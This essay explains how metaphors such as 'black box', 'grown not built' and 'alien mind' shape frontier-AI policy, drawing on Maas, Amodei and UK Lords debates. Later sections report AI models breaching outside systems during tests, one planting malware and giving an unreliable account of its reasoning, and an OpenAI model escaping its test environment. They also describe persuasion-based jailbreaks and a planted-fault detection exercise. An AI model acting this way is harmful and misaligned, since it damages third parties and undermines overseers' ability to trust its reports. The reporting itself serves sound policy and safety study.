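# Metaphors and Analogies Used to Explain Frontier AI to Policymakers

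## What does a comparison do when it is used to explain AI to policymakers?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Few legislators can judge such models directly, so the people who brief them (company staff, academics, civil servants and campaigners) rely on comparisons with things legislators already know. They use some comparisons to describe the technology, as when a witness calls a model a black box. They use others to propose that governments follow a precedent for AI, such as the Manhattan Project or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

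Suppose three witnesses describe the same model to a parliamentary committee, and each can point to something true about it. One calls it a very large autocomplete, like the phone feature that suggests the next word. Another calls it a weapon. The third says its makers grew it rather than built it. Members who hear "autocomplete" will probably ask how often it makes mistakes, or why anyone needs a new law for it. Members who hear "weapon" will want to know who has it, who could steal it and whether a rival state is ahead. After "grown", the natural question is how the makers can tell what it will do.

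### How developers make a frontier model

Developers choose the model's design, its data and its training objective, the score that training tries to improve, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model answers a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes a network of simple processing units in layers, joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with access can copy them like any other file. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. A language model's task is usually to predict the next fragment of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further,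 using selected examples and rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as the right answer to a maths problem. They then turn the model into a product by adding other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access.

All of this takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run a model. Most of it comes from specialised chips. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and the Safety Report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) arithmetic operations in 2025.

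"Autocomplete" fits the pre-training task, "grown" fits how the weights come about, and "weapon" fits some of what people can do with the model, such as writing malware.

### The parts of a comparison

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. An analogy is an explicit comparison from which someone draws a conclusion, such as that AI needs an inspectorate because it resembles nuclear material, which has one. In both cases, the familiar thing is the source and the thing it explains is the target. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2012) use the example of an electric circuit (the target) explained as a plumbing system (the source). The mapping is the list of features that supposedly match: water with current, pipe with wire, and pump with battery. A listener can use the mapping to take something known about plumbing and expect it of circuits, which Gentner and Smith call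 a candidate inference. For example, if a narrower pipe lets less water through, perhaps a thinner wire passes less current. That inference is correct, but the same mapping also suggests that a cut wire spills current as a cut pipe spills water, which is false. Each inference therefore has to be checked separately.

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes structure-mapping, a theory in which two things are analogous when the relations among their parts match, whether or not they look alike. Yet early experiments suggested that people searching their memory tend to retrieve cases with the same surface features, though other researchers later disputed this. If the finding holds for officials, one who hears that a technology is secret, scientific and dangerous may think of the atom bomb well before anything with a similar supply chain.

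A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects more prominent than others. Metaphors can frame an issue, as can definitions and choices of statistics. Scholars use the word "frame" in several incompatible senses, and Stone warns in *Narrative Frames* (2026) that this has led researchers to credit frames with effects that the underlying theory does not predict.

In a briefing, it matters whether a comparison describes AI or proposes a policy. Calling AI a black box describes it but leaves the policy open, since a legislator might respond by demanding explanations, keeping the system out of courtrooms or paying for research. A call for a Manhattan Project proposes what a government should do and leaves the description of AI mostly unspoken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* draws a similar distinction between using analogies to suggest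 ideas and using them to justify conclusions, and adds that the two uses are hard to separate. Description and policy are hard to separate too. Matthijs Maas (2023) points out in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* that proposals modelled on existing international bodies bring in tacit comparisons between AI and whatever those bodies deal with. Someone who asks for an IAEA for AI, for example, has already assumed that AI contains something like uranium, which inspectors could find and count.

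### One mapping in full: data as oil

An older comparison, of data to oil, shows the process from slogan to property rights. At a marketing conference in 2006, the data scientist Clive Humby said that data were like oil because someone had to break them down before they were useful. Scholz (2020) traces the phrase's spread in *Big Data Is Not Big Oil*. Investors and chief executives used it in speeches, and in 2011 the World Economic Forum called personal data the "new oil" and the European Commissioner Neelie Kroes used the same image. Scholz finds that the comparison was based on neither business practice nor scholarship. The speakers wanted to convey that data were valuable, and did not explain how far the likeness went.

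When data are compared to oil, raw records roughly correspond to crude, cleaning and labelling to refining, AI services to engines, and the company that collects the records to the company that drills. The last pair has the largest political consequences, because it suggests that whoever extracts the data owns them. The Economist's *Are data more like oil or sunlight?* (2020) found the comparison partly sound. Data do need refining, and one San Francisco firm, Scale AI, employed 30,000 people to label material such as footage from self-driving cars. Data brokers earned more than $21bn a year. But oil can be burned only once, whereas any number of firms can use the same data at the same time. Data sets are also less interchangeable than barrels of oil, so buyers and sellers struggle to agree on a price, and most data never change hands. Ownership can be unclear too. If a dating site matches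 a couple, for example, it is unclear whether that fact belongs to the couple or to the site.

Scholz's main objection is that comparing data to oil leaves out the living people the data come from. Oil comes from plants and animals that died long ago, and nobody asks for their consent, so the question of whether a company wronged anyone by collecting the data never comes up.

The same source can support the opposite policy, though. Dennis Hirsch, a legal scholar whom Scholz discusses, also compared data to oil, but he matched privacy harms with oil pollution and concluded that data need something like environmental regulation. Scholz doubts that environmental law is a good model because it is so contested. Even so, Hirsch's version shows that the policy a comparison supports depends a lot on which features the speaker picks out.

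Other people compare data to sunlight. They argue that because copying data costs almost nothing, governments, universities and companies should publish theirs for anyone to use. This comparison supports a right of access, which institutions put into practice through open-data programmes. Most governments had one in some form by 2020. The comparison plays down privacy, and it is wrong about cost, since sunlight is free and good data are expensive to produce. Microsoft favoured this view, and The Economist noted that the company earned little from data directly and a good deal from tools for handling them.

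Comparing data to a public utility, like roads or railways, shifts the question to who should manage a shared resource. Options include public investment and bodies such as data trusts and co-operatives, which weigh the interests of the data's producers and users when deciding on access. MIDATA, a Swiss co-operative, does this with its members' health records. Most such projects were small and relied on public funding.

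The labour metaphor draws attention to the people who create data, whom the oil metaphor leaves out. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that these users are doing work, and that treating their data as free leaves them unrewarded and spreads the gains unequally. Because workers have a claim to pay, the metaphor leads to proposals for a functioning market, regulation and something like a trade union for data. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues expect resistance from the dominant platforms, which benefit from getting the data for free.

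Maas holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, while Scholz calls data-as-oil a bad analogy as a matter of logic. They disagree less than it seems. Nobody can refute "data are oil" on its own, but "data are oil, so the collector should own them" contains an inference that can be wrong. An adviser who uses only the bare metaphor is therefore harder to correct.

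### Where metaphors enter policy

Maas's report is the most useful account of how metaphors influence AI policy. It follows a technology through five stages (invention, academic study, regulatory agenda-setting, policymaking, and finally legislation and court rulings) and gives examples of metaphors influencing each one.

During invention, the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and money in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In academic study, the chosen terms affect which disciplines take up a problem and which methods they use. In agenda-setting, they affect which harms get noticed. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines made progress by focusing on the injuries, but this approach did less for the later campaign against "killer robots". In policymaking, officials who call AI a product will turn to product-safety law, which may miss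 risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer harms.

The effect of a comparison is easiest to see in court, because the parties put their comparisons in writing. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the models sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Critics answered that the models store no such copies and are closer to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If the artists' description is right, the companies copied their work, but training may be lawful if the models are more like the inspector. Still, a judge may decide on a result first and choose the comparison afterwards, and the written reasons would look much the same either way.

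The report also collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups.

| Group | What the terms describe | Examples | What one of them brings to the fore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box, brain, alien, software | Black box: opacity, lack of accountability |
| Operation | How AI works | Agent, optimisation process, pattern-matcher | Pattern-matcher: bias, mimicry, fundamental limits |
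| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Tool, animal, legal person, mirror | Animal: liability, protection from abuse |
| Function | How people use AI | Adviser, weapon, strategic asset, the new electricity | Strategic asset: races between states, proliferation |
| Impact | Side effects of AI | Pollutant, usurper of human decisions, catastrophic risk | Societal pollutant: unreliable information online |

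The final column of the list is based on Maas's reading of the literature. It shows what a term could bring to a policymaker's mind, but nobody has measured whether it does. Some of the terms are literal descriptions rather than comparisons, since AI is software and, in an armed drone, part of a weapon. The list is deliberately broad because plain definitions also influence how people think about AI. Maas cites work by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by what it does technically, while policymakers tend to define it by its likeness to human performance. Krafft and colleagues suggested that this might tilt policy towards future threats.

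### The cyberspace case

Maas uses the term "foundational metaphor" for one so embedded in policy that people stop noticing it is a metaphor. The best-documented example comes from the American armed forces. In a passage Maas quotes, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed that officials had several names to choose from for the internet. "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew on its own and cannot be regulated. "Information superhighway" suggests federally funded infrastructure. "Cyberspace" suggests a place, and for more than a decade the military treated it as a "domain" of conflict alongside land, sea, air and outer space.

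Calling the internet a domain makes the lack of military commands, doctrine, budgets and trained personnel for it look like a gap without further argument, because the armed forces have these for attack and defence in the other domains. Maas reports that the language expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. It also affected how lawyers applied international law to operations online. Writers on cybersecurity have since proposed comparisons with public health, ecosystems and architecture instead. These would be more likely to suggest prevention and shared maintenance, much of it work for civilian agencies.

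The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Warfare Beyond Domains* traces the impetus for organising cyber forces to 2010, when William J. Lynn III, then deputy secretary of defense, had his department declare cyberspace a domain of warfare. That declaration came too late to explain how Cyber Command began, because the command's founding memo is from 2009. The broader claim that the word "domain" influenced the organisation of cyber forces still holds, since the vocabulary was in use before the declaration and people inside the department drew on it when they argued for a new command.

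That is good evidence that the metaphor was part of the argument, but weaker evidence that the outcome depended on it. A military with vulnerable networks had reasons to organise their defence whatever metaphor it used, and officials who wanted a command had reason to prefer a word that made one seem natural. In that case the institutional interest came first and the metaphor served it, though the metaphor could still have affected the outcome. The data metaphors raise the same difficulty. The Economist could match oil with American practice and infrastructure with European plans, but this does not show whether the metaphors led to the policies or only described them.

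Experimenters can isolate a metaphor's effect on members of the public by assigning descriptions at random, as in a well-known study that described crime as a beast to some readers and as a virus to others. A single decision to found a military command has no comparison group. The documents can show who used the "domain" metaphor and what they wanted from it, and they make it plausible that the metaphor made Cyber Command easier to establish. But they cannot show whether the Pentagon would have built much the same organisation without it.

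## What do people mean by calling AI a black box, or grown rather than built?

Engineers call a device a black box when they know its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. People in AI policy use the phrase both when a company could show how its system works but refuses to, and when nobody, including the company that made the system, can yet tell how it works.

The COMPAS score, which some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was a black box because its maker treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing, even though the defendant, Eric Loomis, could not examine how the company had calculated his. Publishing the formula would have resolved much of his complaint. Publication helps far less with a frontier model. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights,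 but a person who has all those numbers still cannot tell from them why the model gave a particular answer.

Secrecy calls for disclosure rules and auditors with a right of access. When nobody can explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, governments can fund interpretability research, which tries to do so, and require developers to test what the model does. Confusing the two problems leads to bad rules. A law that made a company explain every sentence its chatbot writes would demand explanations the company does not have, and the company would probably supply plausible stories instead. A company that wants to keep its test results private can also exploit the confusion by telling a committee that nobody really understands neural networks, which is largely true but does not justify withholding the results.

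The House of Lords debated advanced AI twice in January 2026, and access came up both times. On 8 January, Baroness Kidron objected to systems that "the state can neither inspect nor exit" (Hansard, 2026). She mentioned a £240 million defence contract with the American firm Palantir and wanted audits carried out in Britain and procurement that builds British capability. On 29 January, Lord Tarassenko pointed out that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on voluntary agreements with the companies (Hansard, 2026). He asked ministers to consult on the pros and cons of legally compelling developers to open their models for safety testing. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that the institute had tested more than 30 models through close collaboration and that the government thought this the best way to proceed. Compulsory access would protect the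 institute against a company that stopped co-operating, but its testers would still have to make sense of the same billions of numbers as the developer's own staff.

### Where "grown" comes from

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who led one of the first systematic efforts to work out what happens inside neural networks, likes to say that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, brought the saying to a wider audience in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he contrasts generative AI with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at that level of detail why it chose one word over another or made a mistake.

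Later that year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". They argue that because AI is grown, developers cannot reliably give a very capable system the goals they intend, and they want an international halt to developing such systems. Amodei starts from nearly the same description but recommends much milder measures: more interpretability research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. He hopes the export limits would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to understand their models.

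So a legislator can't tell from the word "grown" whether to halt AI development or fund research. The disagreement is mostly about whether researchers can understand the models in time. In 2025 Amodei was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose problems in models within five to ten years, though he feared that AI might advance too fast to leave even that much time. A halt would also end his company's main business, which is a reason to check his timetable against results.

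Baroness Foster told the Lords on 8 January that modern AI systems are grown, not built piece by piece like a machine. From this she concluded that no one understands them, not even their developers. Three weeks later Lord Clement-Jones said that developers grow today's systems through processes they cannot interpret, and he criticised ministers for regulating how people use AI but not how it is developed. His main argument was about future systems more intelligent than any regulator, but the metaphor also supports regulating the development of present ones. If a model acquires its least understood properties during training, a law that first applies when a hospital or bank installs the model takes effect only after those properties have formed. In the earlier debate, Lord Clement-Jones had asked the government whether its approach gave developers "a free pass". Lord Leong answered that AI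 has several layers, from infrastructure and data to models, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate.

The word probably reached some of these peers through briefings. The sponsors of both debates thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for its support. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the group's introductory meetings with British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. García Martínez reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. The piece also quotes an American advocate who met a member of Congress in February 2025 and found that the member did not know that people cannot naturally read the inner workings of a language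 model. These are campaigners' recollections, and nobody surveyed the people concerned. The surprise is still easy to believe, because most people expect software to contain instructions that somebody wrote, and "grown" is most useful in a briefing for correcting that expectation.

### How far training resembles growing

Amodei explains the analogy in a footnote. A grower picks the species, supplies water and sunlight and puts up a trellis, much as a developer picks the model's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Neither can predict the exact structure that results. The following comparison extends his two lists a little.

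| Growing a plant | Training a model | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Architecture, usually a variant of a design called the Transformer | The developer chooses it |
| Water and light | Data and compute | The developer chooses them |
| Trellis and pruning | Training objective, selected examples and rewards | The developer chooses them |
| Exact pattern of roots and branches | Weights, and the internal mechanisms they form | The training algorithm produces them, and nobody specifies them |
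| How the plant does in its first hard winter | Abilities and faults in unfamiliar conditions | Testers and users discover them afterwards |

Baroness Foster's conclusion goes further than this mapping supports. Amodei compares models to economies, snowflakes and human evolution, which people understand in principle but not in detail. Developers know why training reduces errors, and they can usually say which kinds of data would make a model better at chemistry. But they cannot explain the particular mechanism behind a particular answer, so they cannot rule out behaviour they have not yet seen. Amodei gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. At present, people can discover them only by trying them.

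Other parts of the comparison mislead. A released model's weights usually stay fixed until the developer changes them, but a listener may expect the model to keep changing by itself, as a plant keeps growing after someone buys it. Developers are also less sure what they will get than a gardener who sows tomatoes, because they have only a few years' experience with models of this kind and each new one can do things the last could not. In other ways developers have much more control than gardeners, since they can copy a model exactly, restart it repeatedly from the same point, change one sentence of its instructions and compare the results.

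Engineers also write the software around the model in the ordinary way, including the settings that control whether it can reach the internet. A product can fail because of faults in this software as well as in the model.

*AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) offers a version of the comparison that emphasizes the human role. It defines technology as anything humans have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes dogs but not wolves. Generations of breeders shaped the dog by choosing which animals to keep, rather than designing it part by part as an engineer designs a car. "Bred" might be a better word than "grown" for the later stages of training, in which developers repeatedly reward the outputs they prefer.

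### What researchers can read inside a model

For decades, most people in the field thought neural networks were impossible to read. Amodei describes in his essay how that changed. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image models found single neurons (the network's processing units) that responded to recognisable things, such as cars or wheels. They could even trace some of the connections between neurons. For example, a car neuron became active partly because wheel neurons were active for the lower part of the same object.

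Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. To separate the concepts, they used a method from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that each stand for a single concept. They call these combinations features. Some are subtle, such as one for hedging or hesitating and another for kinds of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to label them. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

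Researchers can also change how strongly a feature is active. When Anthropic's staff turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects the output. Anthropic has also traced circuits, the steps by which some features activate others. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin. By April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

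In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei as saying that "maybe" we understand 3% of how AI systems work. On 29 January Lord Clement-Jones dropped the "maybe" and told the House that Amodei admits we understand only 3%. Dividing 30 million features by a billion gives 3%. If that is where the figure comes from, it is the share of one model's concepts that researchers had found, not a measure of how well they understood the model. It would also be a generous estimate, because the total was put at "a billion or more". Someone who knows 3% of the words in a foreign newspaper does not understand 3% of the news, although a few key words may be enough to show what an article is about.

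A few well-chosen features might likewise be enough for a safety check. Anthropic tried this by having one team plant a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and asking other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The result was promising, but the test was easier than a real safety check because the teams knew there was a fault to find. Anthropic then set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

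### A test that went wrong in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice machine. They were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In the incident that worried the company most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

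The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since concluded that it should not have used the model's written reasoning to say what the model believed. Researchers restarted the model at various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed single items of that evidence to fresh copies of the same model, without the earlier history, and these copies were much more likely to classify the items as signs of a real system.

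The episode fits the lower rows of the growth mapping well. Nobody specified that the model should discount evidence that stood in the way of its task, and Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal a problem this serious. None of those checks included a security exercise with both mixed signals about whether the setting was real and a task that had no permitted solution. Researchers then searched the training data and earlier models, back to the start of the Claude 4 series, and found no definitive cause. They found biased reasoning of this sort in some training transcripts, but it did not become more frequent as training went on.

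Yet the company could reduce the behaviour without having established its origin. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes to training explain part of the improvement. In an experiment that supports this, extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to the real world because the models correctly said during the repeat that the setting was simulated.

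Interpretability played a modest part. Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal activity "weakly suggested" that in some cases its statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. The researchers learned more from reading the model's reasoning and rerunning it with altered evidence. This was one investigation by one company, and other teams may have better tools for other questions. But a few months before 2027, interpretability gave only weak evidence on the problem for which Amodei most wanted an internal check, that a model's own account of its behaviour may be unreliable.

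### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals separately with secrecy and with unreadable models. To address secrecy, it requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that regulators can demand, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Stricter duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. Regulators can enforce all these duties without anyone being able to read the models' weights.

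The Act's right to an explanation is similarly limited. A person affected by a decision in a high-risk area such as credit scoring can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but not how the model works internally. Amodei likewise opposes a law that would make companies scan their models' internals, because the methods are too immature for anyone to say what it should require. He does want companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. Stricter rules already exist for some uses, and legislators who favor them do not have to wait for interpretability research to advance. Where the law requires a lender to explain a mortgage decision, Amodei notes, a model's opacity can prevent its use altogether.

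The September assessment shows that a developer can run compulsory evaluations conscientiously and still miss the condition that brings out the fault. The duty to report incidents covers part of that gap. The incidents happened during testing, so a government that requires tests of dangerous abilities also has good reason to require that they be run in secure isolation.

The two phrases could affect who pays in product liability cases. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, which helps when the maker has kept information secret. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect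 is likely, the court must presume one. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

However, in member states that have not removed the defence, a manufacturer escapes liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer could argue that defects in a grown system fit this description exactly. The argument looks weak where a better test would have exposed the fault, and Anthropic has since added such a test to its pre-release checks. It would be stronger for a fault that no known method could have revealed.

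The directive would have done little for the victims of the Claude incidents, because it compensates individuals and the models attacked organisations. The attacks happened during tests the company runs before release and, as Maas warned, treating AI as a product can miss risks that arise during development.

### Whether the phrases excuse the developer

Maas also warns that calling AI a black box can play down the human decisions and value judgements behind a system, and can make the technology look like a single thing that nobody could change. "Grown" is open to a similar complaint, because people do not usually blame growers for conditions they cannot control. Baroness Kidron, speaking just before Baroness Foster, argued against this way of thinking. In her view, AI becomes "unsafe by design" when private companies develop it for profit and without accountability. If it escapes control,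 she said, it will be because people designed systems in which no one is responsible and no one can intervene in time.

The 2026 incidents lend her view considerable support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the models were deliberately run without their usual security safeguards for the evaluation. An outside partner had built the test environment, and the error in its set-up opened the connection. The instructions did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. In its own summary, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic blames "a failure of operational security" as well as two faults in the models' behaviour. An adviser who described the incidents only as a grown system doing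 something unexpected would leave out half of the causes, including those a regulator could most easily have prevented.

But describing AI as "grown" does not have to excuse its developers, since people who raise things they cannot fully predict often carry more responsibility for them. In England and Wales, under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is generally liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. By this analogy, a developer who admits to not knowing what a model will do has given a reason for stronger safeguards and strict liability.

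When an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, American senators did not treat surprising behaviour as an excuse either. Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and, IAPP reports, called its test and its reported failure to limit the damage "reckless". According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell used the incident at a hearing to explore the need for a strong federal system for testing models. We can't tell from either response what the senators would have thought if a witness had first told them that nobody programmed the attack.

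## What follows from describing AI as an alien mind?

A listener who accepts that nobody wrote the rules inside a model will probably ask what training produced instead. A popular answer is an alien mind, meaning an intelligence that never evolved, has no body or childhood, and may not want what people want.

The best argument for the comparison is that the assumptions people use to judge strangers may not hold for a model. People assume that someone who can explain a tax treaty can also count the chairs in a room, and that a colleague who apologises for a mistake probably regrets it. These assumptions work because human abilities come in familiar combinations and human motives fall within a familiar range. A model's abilities and motives may not. Cremer (2024) argues in a talk that developers pick out particular human faculties, such as language, and recombine them to serve particular ends,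 from trading shares to keeping people at their screens, rather than copying the faculties of an average person. Cremer expects the result to be "alien intelligences, not one, but many".

An alien mind could be better at chemistry than any chemist and still have no ambition, no fear of death and no sense of the limits of its knowledge. An official who treated it as a very clever person would trust it too much on some tasks. The official might also mistakenly fear that it wants power, a human trait that people expect of the clever and ambitious.

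### The email, the monster, the species and the country

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the alien comparison in *AI Regulation* (Russell, 2023), his opening statement to a US Senate judiciary subcommittee in July 2023. He recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control, and said humanity had responded as if an alien civilisation had emailed to announce its arrival and received an out-of-office reply. The comparison implies that legislators should prepare before such machines arrive. It fits badly in one respect, since aliens would come on their own schedule, whereas companies decide when to train the next model and governments can influence those companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky used a similar image in Time magazine in March 2023, describing a whole alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people, and called for a worldwide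 shutdown of large training runs. His proposal makes sense only because people can still prevent such an AI from being built.

Russell himself asked for more ordinary measures. He wanted people to have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill, and a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Systems that broke the rules would have to leave the market. He also supported outside testing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. Governments already treat dangerous products in most of these ways, and a senator could vote for all of these measures without believing that AI is an alien mind.

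The shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, a shapeless creature whose makers bred it as a servant and lost control of it. Since late 2022, people in AI have shared a drawing of one wearing a small smiley-face mask. The body stands for the model after pre-training, and the mask for the post-training that makes it polite. The Institute for Law & AI's list of analogies associates this image with inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. It encourages policymakers to focus on containment by disregarding the model's pleasant conversation, testing it in conditions where its politeness might fail, and limiting what it can reach. That is sensible advice, but the drawing exaggerates how separate the two parts are. Post-training adjusts the same weights as pre-training, so the original model does not remain intact underneath. The model also learned from human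 writing, so a crowd of human authors might be a more accurate picture.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested in a 2024 TED talk that people think of AI as something like a new digital species. He described it as a companion to humans and warned against taking the idea too literally. A policymaker who thinks about another species will consider how to live alongside it, perhaps how to negotiate with it, and eventually whether it deserves protection. People who take the metaphor literally could easily end up campaigning for AI rights. Suleyman does not want this, and in 2025 he gave the prospect of such campaigns as one reason companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious.

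Others compare AI to a new species to argue that nobody should create it yet. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, a Senate event, Bourgon (2023) quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Bourgon added that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, and concluded that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current understanding will end in loss of control. The precedent is a real reason for worry, but it isn't enough to support that conclusion, because developers have considerable influence over how models turn out, while other primates had none over how humans did. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) accepts metaphors as aids to intuition but cautions against trusting articles that claim AI will certainly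 cause something because it is just like something else.

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from an October 2024 essay that was mostly about the benefits of AI. He meant millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works much faster than a person. In January 2026 he used the phrase to present AI as a security problem, asking readers to imagine advising a head of state after a country of 50 million such geniuses had suddenly appeared. An adviser would want to know the country's intentions, who might use its people, and how it would affect other countries' economies.

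The word "country" brings to mind the national security council and the intelligence services, and it conveys scale better than talk of a single robot. But a data centre lacks a country's sovereignty, since it stands on some government's territory, draws power from the grid there and belongs to a company that a court can fine. Legislators who picture a foreign power may consider export controls and espionage before they ask what licence conditions the owner should meet. Amodei does acknowledge that the inhabitants' motives could be anything from obedient to very strange, which greatly weakens the analogy with a country of people.

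### Where models resemble people

Russell's testimony contains the main objection to his own image. He told the senators that language models learn to imitate humans and "probably absorb all-too-human goals in the process". The longer *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) gives the reasoning. People use words to pursue goals such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. A system that learns to imitate the words may also learn these goals, as separate modes that a conversation can switch on. Russell's example of this humanlike behaviour was the early Bing chatbot, which told a New York Times journalist at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

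Later experiments support him. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke and colleagues asked a small OpenAI model to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion techniques that work on people, such as citing an authority or getting agreement to a smaller request first, raised the model's compliance from about a third to 72%. This doesn't require the model to feel flattered or awed, since it was trained on many exchanges in which people gave way. A con artist's skills may therefore work on a government agency's chatbots, and describing the model as "alien" would not alert the agency's security staff to that risk.

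The Claude incidents of 2026 also look less alien when compared with human accidents. Investigators often find that human crews, too, discounted evidence that would have stopped them from finishing a task.

Other findings favour the metaphor. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked for its method, the model instead described carrying the one, as a schoolchild would. Later that year, *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud and colleagues, described an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model was trained on them. The second model picked up the preference, although nothing in the numbers referred to any animal. This happened when the two models shared the same starting point. A human teacher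 could not pass on a preference this way, and a regulator who relies on inspecting training data for bad content would miss it.

AI systems also have uneven abilities. Russell's testimony describes Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human, which an average player could beat by using an odd style that would not trouble a person. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell describes a test at Apple that added irrelevant facts to school maths problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, yet every model did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. The models tested have since been replaced several times over, so an adviser should not present the result as a current weakness without trying the test on a current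 model. The broader point, that models generalise poorly, has lasted better. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who in late 2025 still thought that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

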